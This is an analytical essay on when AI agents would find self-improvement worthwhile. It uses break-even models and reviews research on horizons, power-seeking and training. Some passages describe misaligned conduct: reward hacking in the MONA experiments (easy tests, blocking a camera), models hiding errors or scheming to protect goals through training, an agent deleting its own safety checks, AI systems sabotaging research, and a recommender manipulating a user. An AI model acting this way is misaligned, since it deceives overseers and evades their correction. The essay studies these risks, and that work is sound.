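Critics have replied that Gallow's models contain no actions like cognitive enhancement or improving technology, which put an agent in a better position later. His result about pairs of plans could be true even if almost every good plan began with self-improvement. Suppose an agent has twenty equally predictable plans, fifteen of which start with enhancement. The agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but there is a 75 per cent chance that its favourite starts with enhancement.

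One critic suggested a model with a million steps, in which the agent can make small changes to the world or first develop technology that makes every later change larger. If developing the technology takes one step, it uses a millionth of the agent's time and improves all the rest. In a model with only two steps, it would use half. The argument is therefore convincing for agents with long futures, but it assumes the long horizon that makes improvement worthwhile.

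The disagreement also depends on how random desires are assigned. Gallow values each complete history independently, so an agent might love a world in which it delivers milk and hate one in which it first improves itself and then delivers the same milk. Self-improvement then affects the value of the outcome directly, as well as being a means to it. Gallow defends this by arguing that we should not assume an agent is indifferent to how it spends its time. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi, for instance, might not want to interrupt its calculations. But under most practical objectives, the two deliveries would be worth about the same, which makes self-improvement more likely to be useful.

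### What an agent would pay for more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) does not assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery gives the probability of each final outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set.

If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the wider set of lotteries extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the position with the wider set. It would also accept some risk to reach that position. Suppose its best available lottery is worth 0.5 now and would be worth 0.6 after an improvement, but a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. It should try if the chance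 of failure is below one in six.

This argument covers cognitive self-improvement that helps an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. An agent that gains free information can ignore it and act as before, so it loses none of its earlier options. But Tarsney points out that information is almost never free, and that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. An agent that spends an hour improving itself can no longer deliver the milk within that hour. Each choice then leaves open some options that the other closes, so the result about wider sets of options does not apply.

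No general measure of power can settle all such cases, because which option gives an agent more useful power can depend on its goals. In a version of Tarsney's example with ten possible outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest equally likely. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first option and rule out the disaster. An agent that wants only one particular outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 25 per cent chance of that outcome instead of 11 per cent.

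Tarsney thinks an agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would accept large risks for that, unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a great deal by trying. This is close to Bostrom's special case. The argument also assumes that the agent would gain this power in time to use it, because an agent whose objective ends tonight gains nothing from controlling the world next year.

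### How much an agent would invest

Thorstad, like Gallow, separates what would help an agent from what it would pursue. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that even if many agents pursue power, it doesn't follow that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity.

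Self-improvement is also a matter of degree. Like a worker close to retirement in the Ben-Porath model, an AI agent with a short-term objective might still invest a little, for example by spending a few seconds checking its method before starting a task. That would count as self-improvement, but it would be very different from spending months redesigning itself. So even if almost any agent would improve itself, we would still know little about how much.

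Thorstad's last objection is that counting the possible reward functions that favour a behaviour does not show how likely an actual agent is to have one of them. There are many more ways to harm an old woman crossing the street than to help her, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. Training and design shape an agent's goals, including how far into the future they extend, so those goals are not a random sample of all possible ones. If training reliably produces objectives that end with the current task, it matters little that most imaginable objectives extend further. But if training accidentally produces longer ones, a developer's intention to build a short-horizon agent would offer little protection.

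## When self-improvement pays for an agent with a short objective

An agent whose objective ends this evening may still have time to benefit from an improvement, because software can sometimes change in minutes. The break-even formula for workers also applies to agents, with hours in place of years.

### From years to hours

Each part of the human model has a counterpart for an AI agent.

| Part of the model | Worker | AI agent |
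|---|---|---|
| Remaining horizon | Years until retirement | Time until the objective stops counting results or the agent goes out of use, whichever comes first |
| Cost | Forgone earnings, tuition | Task output given up, computing power |
| Depreciation | Forgetting, obsolescence | Lost or outdated notes, replacement of the model |
| Discounting | Impatience, risk of death | Discount factor, risk of interruption |
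| Diminishing returns | Learning twice as much in a year costs more than twice as much | Later improvements are harder to find |

Suppose an agent can stop work for half an hour to rewrite one of its tools, and will then get 10 per cent more done in every hour. It breaks even if it has 5.5 hours left when it stops. Similarly, a worker who takes a half-year course that adds 10 per cent to their pay needs a horizon of 5.5 years to break even. In both cases the horizon has to be at least 11 times as long as the time spent on the improvement. Without discounting or depreciation, only that ratio and the size of the gain matter.

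| Gain in output | Horizon needed, as a multiple of the cost | Longest improvement worth making with 8 hours left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 5 minutes |
| 10% | 11 | 44 minutes |
| 50% | 3 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 100% | 2 | 4 hours |

An agent that has eight hours left and can improve itself in 12 minutes has 40 times as long as the improvement takes. The ratio is the same for a 25-year-old who takes a one-year course and retires at 65, so eight hours is not a short horizon for that agent. But an agent with only one hour left should spend half an hour rewriting itself only if that would at least double its hourly output.

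A yearly discount rate of 5 per cent makes no practical difference over a single day, but the risk of interruption can. If an agent faces a 5 per cent hourly risk that someone will shut it down for good, the break-even horizon for the half-hour rewrite rises from 5.5 to 6.3 hours. At a risk above about 19 per cent an hour, the rewrite lowers the agent's expected output however long its horizon is.

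Training can also make an agent impatient. Tannira and Bettencourt note that researchers who train agents by reward choose the discount factor mostly for computational convenience. If each step takes a minute, even a factor of 0.99 leaves a reward an hour away with only 55 per cent of its value. An agent that discounted this steeply would reject the half-hour rewrite however long it expected to run.

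### One copy improves and all of them benefit

A worker who takes a course cannot pass on what she learned without spending time teaching her colleagues. An agent can save a better tool where other copies of the same system can use it at once. Suppose one of N copies spends c hours on an improvement that raises every copy's output by a share a. The group loses c hours of one copy's work and then gains Na hours' worth of work in every hour that follows. The break-even horizon is

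H = c + c/(Na).

For the half-hour rewrite with a 10 per cent gain, the results are:

| Number of copies | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 hours |
| 10 | 1 hour |
| 100 | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.505 hours, or just over 30 minutes |

With 1,000 copies, the group recovers the time spent on the improvement 18 seconds after it is ready. The horizon still has to be longer than the half hour of work, unless several copies share that work. If all 1,000 could divide it perfectly, they would break even about 20 seconds from the start, but few programming jobs divide that well.

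Copies may also need time to start using an improvement. If each copy has to spend a minute reading instructions, the break-even horizon for 1,000 copies rises to about 41 minutes, because a copy that becomes 10 per cent more productive needs ten minutes of work to make up for the minute it spent reading.

These results hold only if the objective of the copy doing the work includes what the other copies produce. If it includes only that copy's own output, the break-even horizon is 5.5 hours however many copies there are. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib gives a reason to expect the narrower objective. Training usually has to reward a system for what it does itself, because a system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn little about making them. If an agent's goal covers only its own output, an exact copy of it would compete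 with it for resources. Rewarding a team of agents for a joint result might produce the broader objective instead.

### When to stop improving and start producing

An agent may be able to go on improving itself. Suppose it can spend each hour either on its task or on self-improvement, and that its productivity grows at a constant rate g while it is improving. After s hours of improvement, it can produce e^(gs) times as much per hour as at the start, and it has H − s hours left. Its total output is

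e^(gs) × (H − s).

A little more improvement raises productivity in proportion to g, but uses up part of the remaining time. The gain outweighs the lost time as long as g is greater than 1/(H − s). The agent should invest until 1/g hours remain and then produce until the end. If it has less than 1/g hours to begin with, it should start producing immediately. In the Ben-Porath model, people similarly study full-time until a fixed number of years before retirement when learning has no diminishing returns.

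At a growth rate of 10 per cent an hour, the agent should switch to production when ten hours remain. The table measures output in hours of work at the agent's original speed.

| Horizon | Time spent improving | Total output | Output without improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 hours | 2 hours | 12.2 | 12 |
| 20 hours | 10 hours | 27.2 | 20 |
| 40 hours | 30 hours | 201 | 40 |

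An agent with eight hours should not spend any of them on self-improvement, while one with forty should spend three quarters of its time on it and will produce five times as much as it would have otherwise. A modest difference in the objective's horizon can therefore determine whether the agent improves itself. Just above the ten-hour threshold, though, the agent gains so little from self-improvement that a small error in its estimate of g would cancel the benefit.

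The risk of interruption makes the agent start producing earlier. If the risk is 5 per cent an hour, the agent should switch from investing to producing with 13.9 hours left, and if it is 10 per cent or more, the agent should never invest. Without an end date, an agent that faced a risk lower than its growth rate would always gain by investing a little longer, so it would never start producing. Tannira and Bettencourt find the same problem for any reward that always grows faster than the discount rate. Real improvements presumably do not continue at a constant rate forever.

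Diminishing returns reduce the amount of improvement that is worthwhile, as this comparison for a 40-hour horizon illustrates:

| How productivity grows | Time spent improving | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| By 10% an hour, compounding | 30 hours | 201 |
| Each hour adds 10% of the original level | 15 hours | 62.5 |
| By 10% an hour at first, with the rate halving every 5 hours | 8.3 hours | 52 |

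In all three cases, the agent should stop improving when the current growth rate multiplied by the hours left falls to 1. An agent with eight hours should therefore start producing at once in all three, because growth never exceeds 10 per cent an hour.

Returns to self-improvement can also diminish within each hour, as they do for people in the standard Ben-Porath model. The agent should then combine self-improvement with work and gradually spend less time on self-improvement.

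### What lasts beyond a session

An improvement is worth the effort only if it lasts long enough. A language model can use information in its context, the text it has received and written so far, but that information is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it. Saved notes, tools and code remain useful in later sessions as long as the agent can find them and they still apply. Changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, last until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

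Losing an improvement all at once when a session ends shortens the agent's horizon, while losing it gradually works like the depreciation of a worker's skills. If the 10 per cent gain from the half-hour rewrite fades by 10 per cent an hour, the break-even horizon rises from 5.5 to 7.4 hours. If it fades by more than 20 per cent an hour, the agent never recovers the half hour.

According to *Auto-Dreamer* (2026), most memory systems update an agent's notes during or immediately after a session, so each update draws on only one session. The paper's method works between sessions and looks for lessons across many of them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) proposes changing the model itself, by alternating periods of use with periods in which the model consolidates what it has recently learned.

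Saved knowledge can become useless at very different speeds. *Evolve* (2026) describes a store of knowledge for small language models in which some entries are useful only for the current question and others have an expiry date. A periodic clean-up deletes temporary and expired entries, then moves the rest into permanent storage. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) finds that systems tend either to keep so much that useful notes are hard to find, or to compress their notes so heavily that they lose rare but vital facts. According to the paper, researchers still don't know how to judge a note's importance without knowing what the agent will need later.

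Maintaining a large library of reusable agent procedures can cost little. *SkillOps* (2026) tested a program that does this, and one pass through 2,000 procedures took nine calls to a language model and cost about a quarter of a cent. People often have to keep practising a skill to retain it, but a stored program needs maintenance only when something it depends on changes.

### Training a smaller model for longer

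AI developers already make investments that only heavy use repays. A developer trains a language model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it. The Chinchilla scaling laws, an influential set of formulas for choosing a model's size and amount of training data, took only the cost of training into account. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use. The total computation for a model is roughly

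6N × D₁ + 2N × D₂,

where N is the number of weights, D₁ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in training, and D₂ is the number of tokens the model processes in use. A smaller model needs more training to reach the same quality but costs less to run.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a standard 13-billion-weight model and expects people to use it for 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-weight model for longer would reduce the total computation for training and use by 17 per cent. By these figures, the computation saved in use makes up for the extra training after about 0.6 trillion tokens. If the developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-weight model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the reduction is 28 per cent. If the developer expects the model to be used for far fewer tokens than it is trained on, choosing a smaller model saves almost no computation.

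Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to check whether small models keep improving with much more data. Quality was still rising at 10,000 training tokens per weight, about 500 times the ratio usually considered efficient, but each gain took far more data than the last. The calculation assumes that developers can predict demand before training. If a better model replaces theirs after six months, the extra training may cost more than it saves.

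Their analysis covered systems that generate a single answer to each question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends it to systems that generate several answers and benefit from more attempts. Each attempt adds to the compute needed to use the model, which strengthens the case for training a small model for longer.

### Preparing before a question arrives

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, studied how a model can prepare while it would otherwise be idle. They split mathematics problems into background information and a question. Before seeing the question, the model worked out what it could from the background and rewrote that background in a more useful form. Once the question arrived, it could reach the same accuracy as without preparation using about a fifth of the computation.

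That figure leaves out the computation spent on preparation. With that included, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared the same background. With fewer questions, preparation was less worthwhile. The result assumes that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting, because fast responses use computers less efficiently.

How soon preparation pays off depends heavily on the assumed token prices. If preparation takes 5,000 tokens and saves 200 on each question, it recovers its cost after 25 questions when all tokens have the same price. If tokens cost ten times as much while a user is waiting, it does so within three. A model gives up little by using idle time, as the German early retirees gave up little by using their free time.

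Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. In some of Lin and colleagues' tests, five sets of preparatory notes generally worked better than ten. In a test on software changes involving at least three files, preparation reduced later computation by a factor of up to about 1.5 when the model had a small computing budget. With a large budget, the model did better without preparation, perhaps because the agent that explored more files beforehand also edited more of them.

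### Agents that write their own skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with programs, that an AI agent can open when a task needs it. Following written instructions can take a lot of computation, because the model has to process them again at every step, along with everything it has done so far. In the main study of *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026), a first-time request took a median of 14 model calls. The paper proposes turning the mechanical parts of a skill into programs that later requests can reuse, so that the model is needed only for judgement.

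*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, says that reusing a skill has to save enough to justify the resources spent on creating, finding and managing it. Studies often leave out some of those resources. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, points out that results from an established skill library do not show whether building a new one would be worthwhile for a short period of use. An agent with a short objective has to decide whether to build one unless it can use an existing library.

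In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured the full cost. They gave agents 100 tasks, such as analysing logs, converting data and reviewing code for security problems. The agent worked without skills in one condition, wrote a skill before attempting the task in another, and wrote one after a first attempt in a third. A fresh session then repeated the task using the skill.

On a subset of 12 tasks, the small model GPT-5.4 mini scored 81.0 per cent without skills and 79.8 per cent with them, whether it wrote them before or after a first attempt. The whole process cost $1.26 without skills, $3.75 with skills written before the attempt and $4.13 with skills written after it. Reuse could never recover the extra money, because a session that reused a skill was no cheaper than one that started from scratch. Reuse did save time, but the agent would have had to reuse a skill 14 times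 to recover the time spent writing it before the attempt, or 9 times if it wrote the skill afterwards.

Results on the full set of tasks varied widely. MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 91.0 to 94.5 per cent with skills written after a first attempt, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8 to 4.8 per cent with skills written beforehand. Both models ran in the same agent program, and some models performed very differently in another. Peng and colleagues suggest that a skill based on one attempt can include details that do not apply to the next.

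The experiment ran each task only once per condition, so chance may account for some of the differences. In a check on four tasks, a session with an empty skill scored 20 points higher than one without skills, while a session with a real skill scored only 4 points higher. The agents also reused each skill only on the task it was written for, so the results don't show whether it would help with similar tasks. Better models may write more useful skills, but these results suggest that many attempts at self-improvement fail for reasons unrelated to the horizon.

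### Who decides to invest

In all these cases, people decided that the investment should happen.

| Investment | Who decides | What makes it pay |
|---|---|---|
| Longer training of a smaller model (Sardana and colleagues) | Developer | Heavy use over the model's lifetime |
| Preparation during idle time (Lin and colleagues) | Operator of the system | Several predictable questions about the same material |
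| Skills written by an agent (Peng and colleagues) | Researchers, who instruct the agent to write them | Frequent reuse of skills that work |

The examples show when preparation is worthwhile, but we can't infer from them what an agent would choose. They also show that a short objective can provide only limited protection, because a company that expects to use a system for two years has good reason to improve it, even if the system's objective never extends beyond the current task. Employers similarly have reasons to train a worker that differ from her own reasons to learn.

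### A machine that proves an improvement is worthwhile

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical system that would make the decision itself. It can rewrite any part of its program, including the part that searches for improvements. At time t, its goal is to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over the rest of its lifetime, which ends at T:

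E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

The machine rewrites itself only after proving that it will obtain more reward by doing so now than by continuing with its present program. The present program would keep searching for an even better rewrite, so the proof must account for what the machine might gain by waiting. Time spent on improvement counts against rewriting because it leaves less time to collect rewards before T.

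Several of Schmidhuber's examples depend on how much time is left. For a machine with a long lifetime, doubling the speed of one of its routines is easily worth the short time it takes. A machine that will run for 100 years might spend ten of them building faster hardware. By the break-even formula, this is worthwhile if the new hardware increases its yearly reward by more than about 11 per cent. With only 15 years left, the hardware would have to more than triple the yearly reward. In another example, an agent has no food at 8 p.m. and the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, so it should leave immediately and plan the details later.

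The kind of reward matters as well as the horizon. In one task, an agent has to find the shortest route through a network by a deadline, and only its best route by then counts. It can spend much of the time improving its search method without losing any reward. In a task that gives more reward for an earlier answer, such as proving a theorem as quickly as possible, every hour of preparation counts against the reward. Two agents with the same deadline may therefore invest very different amounts of time in self-improvement.

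A long lifetime does not always favour greater intelligence either. If the machine can get the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, it may delete the part of its program that searches for improvements, much as a sea squirt digests part of its brain. In other environments, the machine may be able to extend its lifetime, as a worker can extend a career by retiring later, so its horizon depends partly on its own decisions.

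Schmidhuber's machine can use only improvements it can prove worthwhile with its available time and computing power. An ordinary agent would have to estimate the benefits, and could easily invest too much or too little. The machine can also change its goal, but only after proving that the change would be better according to its existing goal. Without such a proof, an agent risks creating a more capable system that pursues a different goal.

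### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

Salib argues that a capable AI has a strong reason not to improve itself, because the improved system might not share its current goals. People have not found a reliable way to make an AI system share their goals, which researchers call the alignment problem. An AI that trains a more capable successor, or retrains itself, faces the same problem.

Training the successor on the same objective may not solve this problem, because a system can learn a goal that usually leads to reward in training but differs from the one its designers intended. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers rewarded a system for opening chests with keys when keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

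A system that learns to make paperclips by bending metal might come to value the bending itself. If its successor discovers that casting them is faster, the successor might come to value casting instead. It would make more paperclips, but the original system would regard it as a failure because it did less bending.

A longer horizon does not remove this risk. Suppose that the half-hour rewrite changes the agent's goals with probability q, and that an agent with changed goals produces nothing the original agent values. The rewrite is then worthwhile only if (1 − q)(1 + a)(H − c) is greater than H.

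| Chance that the goals change | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 hours |
| 5% | 11.6 hours |
| 8% | 42 hours |
| Above 9.1% | Never |

With more time, a successful improvement produces more, but the agent also loses more if the improvement changes its goals. If the risk of that change is high enough, the agent should refuse the improvement even if the agent will run forever. An improvement that doubled the agent's output would be worth a risk of almost 50 per cent. The acceptable risk would be lower if the changed agent worked against the original goal instead of ignoring it.

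Salib's argument against self-improvement is also much stronger for some methods than others. He says the danger is clearest when an AI retrains itself or trains a new system, and he considers faster hardware a relatively low-risk alternative. Notes and tools leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are probably less likely to alter its goals, although misleading instructions could still change what it does.

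A short objective reduces the benefits of self-improvement, but it can also remove a reason for caution. An agent whose objective ends tonight has no reason to care what its successor does tomorrow. It would avoid a change that might disrupt today's work, but not one whose harms would appear only later.

Salib expects AI systems to recognise the danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to solve the alignment problem. He points out that most people can understand the danger and GPT-4 could explain it, while only a few experts can advance AI research. He therefore predicts that AI systems will want to pause when they reach roughly human ability. But a system that can explain the argument may not act on it, and one trained to follow its developer's instructions might help with its own retraining anyway.

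Competition could also lead AI systems to improve themselves even if each would prefer that none did. Salib thinks they might cooperate more easily than people, for example by letting one another inspect their code. He acknowledges that people may keep building more capable systems whatever existing ones prefer, and suggests that AI systems might try to prevent this by sabotaging the research.

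## Whether AI systems respond to their horizon, and whether short objectives stay short

The break-even calculations show what an agent should do if it takes its remaining horizon into account, but not whether AI systems do take it into account. Researchers can study that with some of the methods they use on people.

### GPT-3 on the Horizon Task

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave the language model GPT-3 a written version of the Horizon Task, in which players have either one or six free choices left. People explore more when they have six. GPT-3 showed no significant increase in either directed or random exploration with six.

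GPT-3 still scored well. Binz and Schulz measured regret, which is how much less the chosen machine pays on average than the better one. GPT-3's regret averaged 2.72 points, compared with 3.24 for people. In the long games, GPT-3 started out better than people but improved less, and people had caught up by the last choice. A good score therefore doesn't show that a player is taking the horizon into account.

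The result is weaker evidence that the horizon doesn't affect GPT-3's choices than it sounds. The standard error for directed exploration was about twice the increase that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues found among students, so the test could easily have missed an effect of that size. GPT-3 also strongly tended to choose the machine it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggest that this is partly because it was trained to predict the next word, and a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

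The 2022 result from GPT-3 is a poor guide to how many current models would play. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, and it answered without reasoning first. These newer models reason at length before they answer, and developers also train them by trial and error on long tasks.

### How a language model values later money

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues studied discounting more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking language models to choose between outcomes, including sums of money at different delays. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward delayed by t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, where k sets how steep the curve is. Value falls quickly over the first few months and slowly after that, as psychologists also find in people.

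An agent that discounted its own results this way could keep postponing self-improvement. Suppose k is 0.5 a month, and an improvement lowers output by 10 units now and raises it by 12 units a month later. The agent values the later gain at only 8 units today, so it refuses. But if it considers making the same improvement in a year, it values the loss at 1.43 units and the gain at 1.60, so it plans to go ahead. When the year is up, it refuses again. With a constant discount rate, as in Bostrom's space probe example, it would make the same decision at either date.

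GPT-4o may not discount the later results of its own work at all. It has no use for money, and its answers about money may reflect what people have written. A model that chooses $100 today in a questionnaire could still work through a long programming task without favoring quick results.

Neither experiment tests self-improvement. To do that, researchers could give an agent a task, tell it that either two or fifty similar tasks will follow, and let it spend some of its time building a tool. An agent that responds to its horizon should build the tool more often when fifty tasks will follow than when two will. It should build the tool less often if the tool will be deleted after the first task, or if the later tasks don't count towards its objective. None of the agent experiments described so far makes this comparison. Peng and colleagues, for example, told their agents to write skills, so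 the agents did not have to decide whether the effort was worthwhile.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

Researchers have worked out in more detail how the horizon affects a different kind of investment, in which an AI system changes what a person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a system that recommends content to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first one costs the system 100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rewards each further one with 100 points. Over n steps, the system earns

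100 × (n − 2)

points by influencing him, and nothing by leaving him alone. It breaks even at two steps and gains from three onwards.

Carroll and colleagues use this and other examples to reconcile the views of earlier researchers, some of whom recommended short horizons to prevent such influence while others recommended long ones. They identify three effects of a longer horizon, and each has a counterpart in self-improvement.

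| Effect of a longer horizon | Example with influence | Example with self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| More plans become possible | Changing someone's views over many conversations | Rewriting a tool when the job takes longer than one training episode |
| More time remains to recover the cost | Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Building a tool before starting work |
| Later harm starts to count | Avoiding clickbait, which loses users' trust | Avoiding a quick fix that will cause errors next week |

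The first two effects make a short-horizon agent less likely to improve itself. If an improvement takes an hour and training episodes last half an hour, the agent never finishes it in training and so is never rewarded for it. Even if there is time to finish, the break-even condition still applies.

The third effect works in the opposite direction. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly because a system that maximised immediate engagement would favour clickbait. Similarly, an agent that counts only today's output might delete slow safety checks from its own code to increase that output. A longer horizon would discourage this short-term form of self-improvement.

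Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of models, influencing a person is always worthwhile over a long enough horizon if it permanently raises the average reward per step. Influencing the person involves a one-time loss of reward, whose effect on the average shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. Omohundro's claim that a permanent improvement is worth making rests on the same reasoning. Both conclusions can fail if the agent discounts later rewards.

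Influence is only partly comparable to self-improvement, because it raises the reward by changing the person who gives it rather than the agent's work. An agent may therefore be able to benefit from influencing someone within a single step. If a recommendation changes Bob's mind before he scores it, even a system with a one-step horizon gains from the change. A tool that takes a whole step to build could raise the reward only in later steps.

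### Training one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way of shortening the horizon during training in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning, or training by reward, credits an action for rewards that arrive several steps later. MONA credits each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later.

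In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because the program was then more likely to pass. With MONA it did not, because writing an easy test earned no credit for the later success. In another experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes for more reward, while with MONA it learned to do the task as intended.

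Writing an easy test is a kind of investment, because it raises the agent's reward on the next step. Building a tool before starting a task has the same structure, so MONA should not teach an agent to do this unless the overseer approves. The overseer would then decide how much self-improvement is worthwhile. An overseer who takes a long view might encourage a lot of it, even though training never gives the agent credit for more than one step.

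These experiments show what the agents learned to do in a few small environments. They leave open what a more capable model trained this way would try to achieve, and whether it would value anything beyond the current step.

### The case for useful short-term systems

Developers have less reason to build agents with long-term goals if agents with short-term goals can do most of the useful work. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman expect that they can. They compare these short-term agents to engineers and artists, whose work other people can judge as soon as it is finished. By contrast, nobody can judge a chief executive's strategy with confidence until years later.

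They give two main reasons. Training needs huge numbers of examples with quick feedback, which suits short tasks. And the world is so chaotic that, beyond some point, even a very intelligent planner predicts little better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that a superhuman engineer would be much more useful than a superhuman chief executive, and that people assisted by short-term AI could compete with an AI that has long-term goals.

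Barak and Edelman support their argument with the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, though the company heads earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence that intelligence matters little for long-term planning, because companies also choose leaders for experience, contacts and personality, which would lower their average score even if intelligence helped a great deal.

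The argument from chaos is also less relevant to self-improvement than to detailed plans. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out, in a comment on the version posted on the forum LessWrong (*AI will change the world but won't take it over*), that resources and technology can keep growing for a very long time. Barak replied that a simple rule could capture the predictable part of such a trend, and that the rest was noise. But "become more capable" is a simple rule. A ten-year-old girl doesn't know what job she will have at 40, but she still benefits from learning to read. If an agent's objective extends far into the future, uncertainty may even favour general skills over preparation for one outcome.

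### Pressure towards longer goals

Competition is the simplest reason to doubt that developers will keep objectives short. A contributor to the online discussion *Why might general intelligences have long term goals* argues that organisations whose AI systems have long-term goals will outperform those that combine short-term systems with human planners. This contradicts Barak and Edelman's prediction, and neither side has tested its claim.

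The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes lists three arguments for expecting AI systems that pursue outcomes ruthlessly, based on competition between systems, competition within a system, and the effects of training. He thinks all three are broadly correct. However, a system can pursue an outcome ruthlessly and still have a deadline, like a chess robot whose only goal is to win the current game.

*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that the more an AI's success depends on making long plans and revising them when things go wrong, the more consistently the AI will steer events towards particular results. The same gap weakens this argument. An agent that takes a month to build a website does need an objective that lasts at least until the website is finished, which leaves plenty of time for self-improvement along the way. But the argument gives no reason for the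 objective to last longer than the job.

Long jobs therefore give agents a reason to improve themselves even if every objective ends on schedule. An agent with a month of work ahead can save many times the half hour it spends on a rewrite. As developers assign longer tasks, more self-improvement becomes worthwhile, even if training shapes goals as it does now.

### Goals that reach beyond training

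In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether training could produce goals that extend beyond the episode, which he defines as the period whose consequences can directly affect the model's training. He discusses two ways this might happen.

One method is to train on long episodes, for example a month each. Training can then penalise a model for ignoring what happens three weeks later, but not for ignoring what happens in a century. It also discourages the model from openly giving up reward within the month for the sake of the distant future. On this argument, month-long episodes put no more direct pressure on a model to value the distant future than five-minute ones do.

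Carlsmith nevertheless suspects that long episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on long episodes gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and becomes better at predicting them, so it may come to value some of them for their own sake. He calls part of this intuition "very hazy" and says he does not know how to justify it. It might be justified if a five-minute limit were simpler than a month-long one, but he is not convinced that it is.

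The other way is to use short episodes to teach long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants an AI to maximise its yearly profit can't wait a year to score each training attempt, but it could reward actions that seem likely to raise profit by the end of the year. The model might learn to value the profit, which would extend its goal beyond the episode as the developers wanted, or it might learn only to impress whoever gives the reward. The developers may also get a different long-term goal from the one they intended, since an evaluator who sees only the first few days can't tell whether the model's plans would later harm other people.

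Commenters on Barak and Edelman's essay raised the possibility that developers could unintentionally lengthen an AI's objective by correcting its mistakes. Suppose developers reward a programming agent for code that looks good on the day it is written, and the agent learns to hide errors. They find the errors a month later and train it not to do this again. The agent might learn to write code without hidden errors, or it might learn to hide errors well enough that nobody finds them within a month. In the second case, its objective now covers a month instead of a day.

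They also discussed how long-term goals could survive short-term training. A model that already had such a goal, and understood how training worked, might perform well on every short task so that training would leave the goal alone. Its behaviour would look the same as that of a model that valued only the task. Barak questioned where the long-term goal would come from. The explanation is incomplete without an answer, because good performance can protect only a goal the model already has.

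Safety training also pushes models toward longer horizons. Carlsmith points out that developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. An agent that cared about nothing after today would have no reason of its own to refuse. But concern about future harm doesn't have to make an agent improve itself. A rule against poisoning next year's drinking water limits what an agent may do today, and the agent can follow it perfectly without becoming more capable.

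Carlsmith also argues that short-term agents could do long-term work under supervision. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year and asks an AI for one step at a time. The AI values only the reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise good steps, even ones she couldn't have thought of, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that really lead to the money. One of those steps could be to improve the AI. This arrangement fails if she can't tell good steps from bad ones. Carlsmith also agrees with critics that someone could fairly easily turn such an AI into a long-term planner.

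### When a short-term agent acts for the future

Even an agent that values only the present might sometimes help its later selves. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, illustrates this with a button that gives an agent 1 point now and takes 10 points from it in the next episode. An agent that maximises only its current score should press the button.

But the agent might reason that the agent in the previous episode was almost identical and faced the same choice. If both make the same decision, pressing the button means gaining 1 point and losing 10, and not pressing it means neither. An agent that reasons this way would not press the button, even though it places no value on the next episode. The same reasoning would lead it to spend 1 point on notes worth 10 to its successor, because it would believe its predecessor had done the same.

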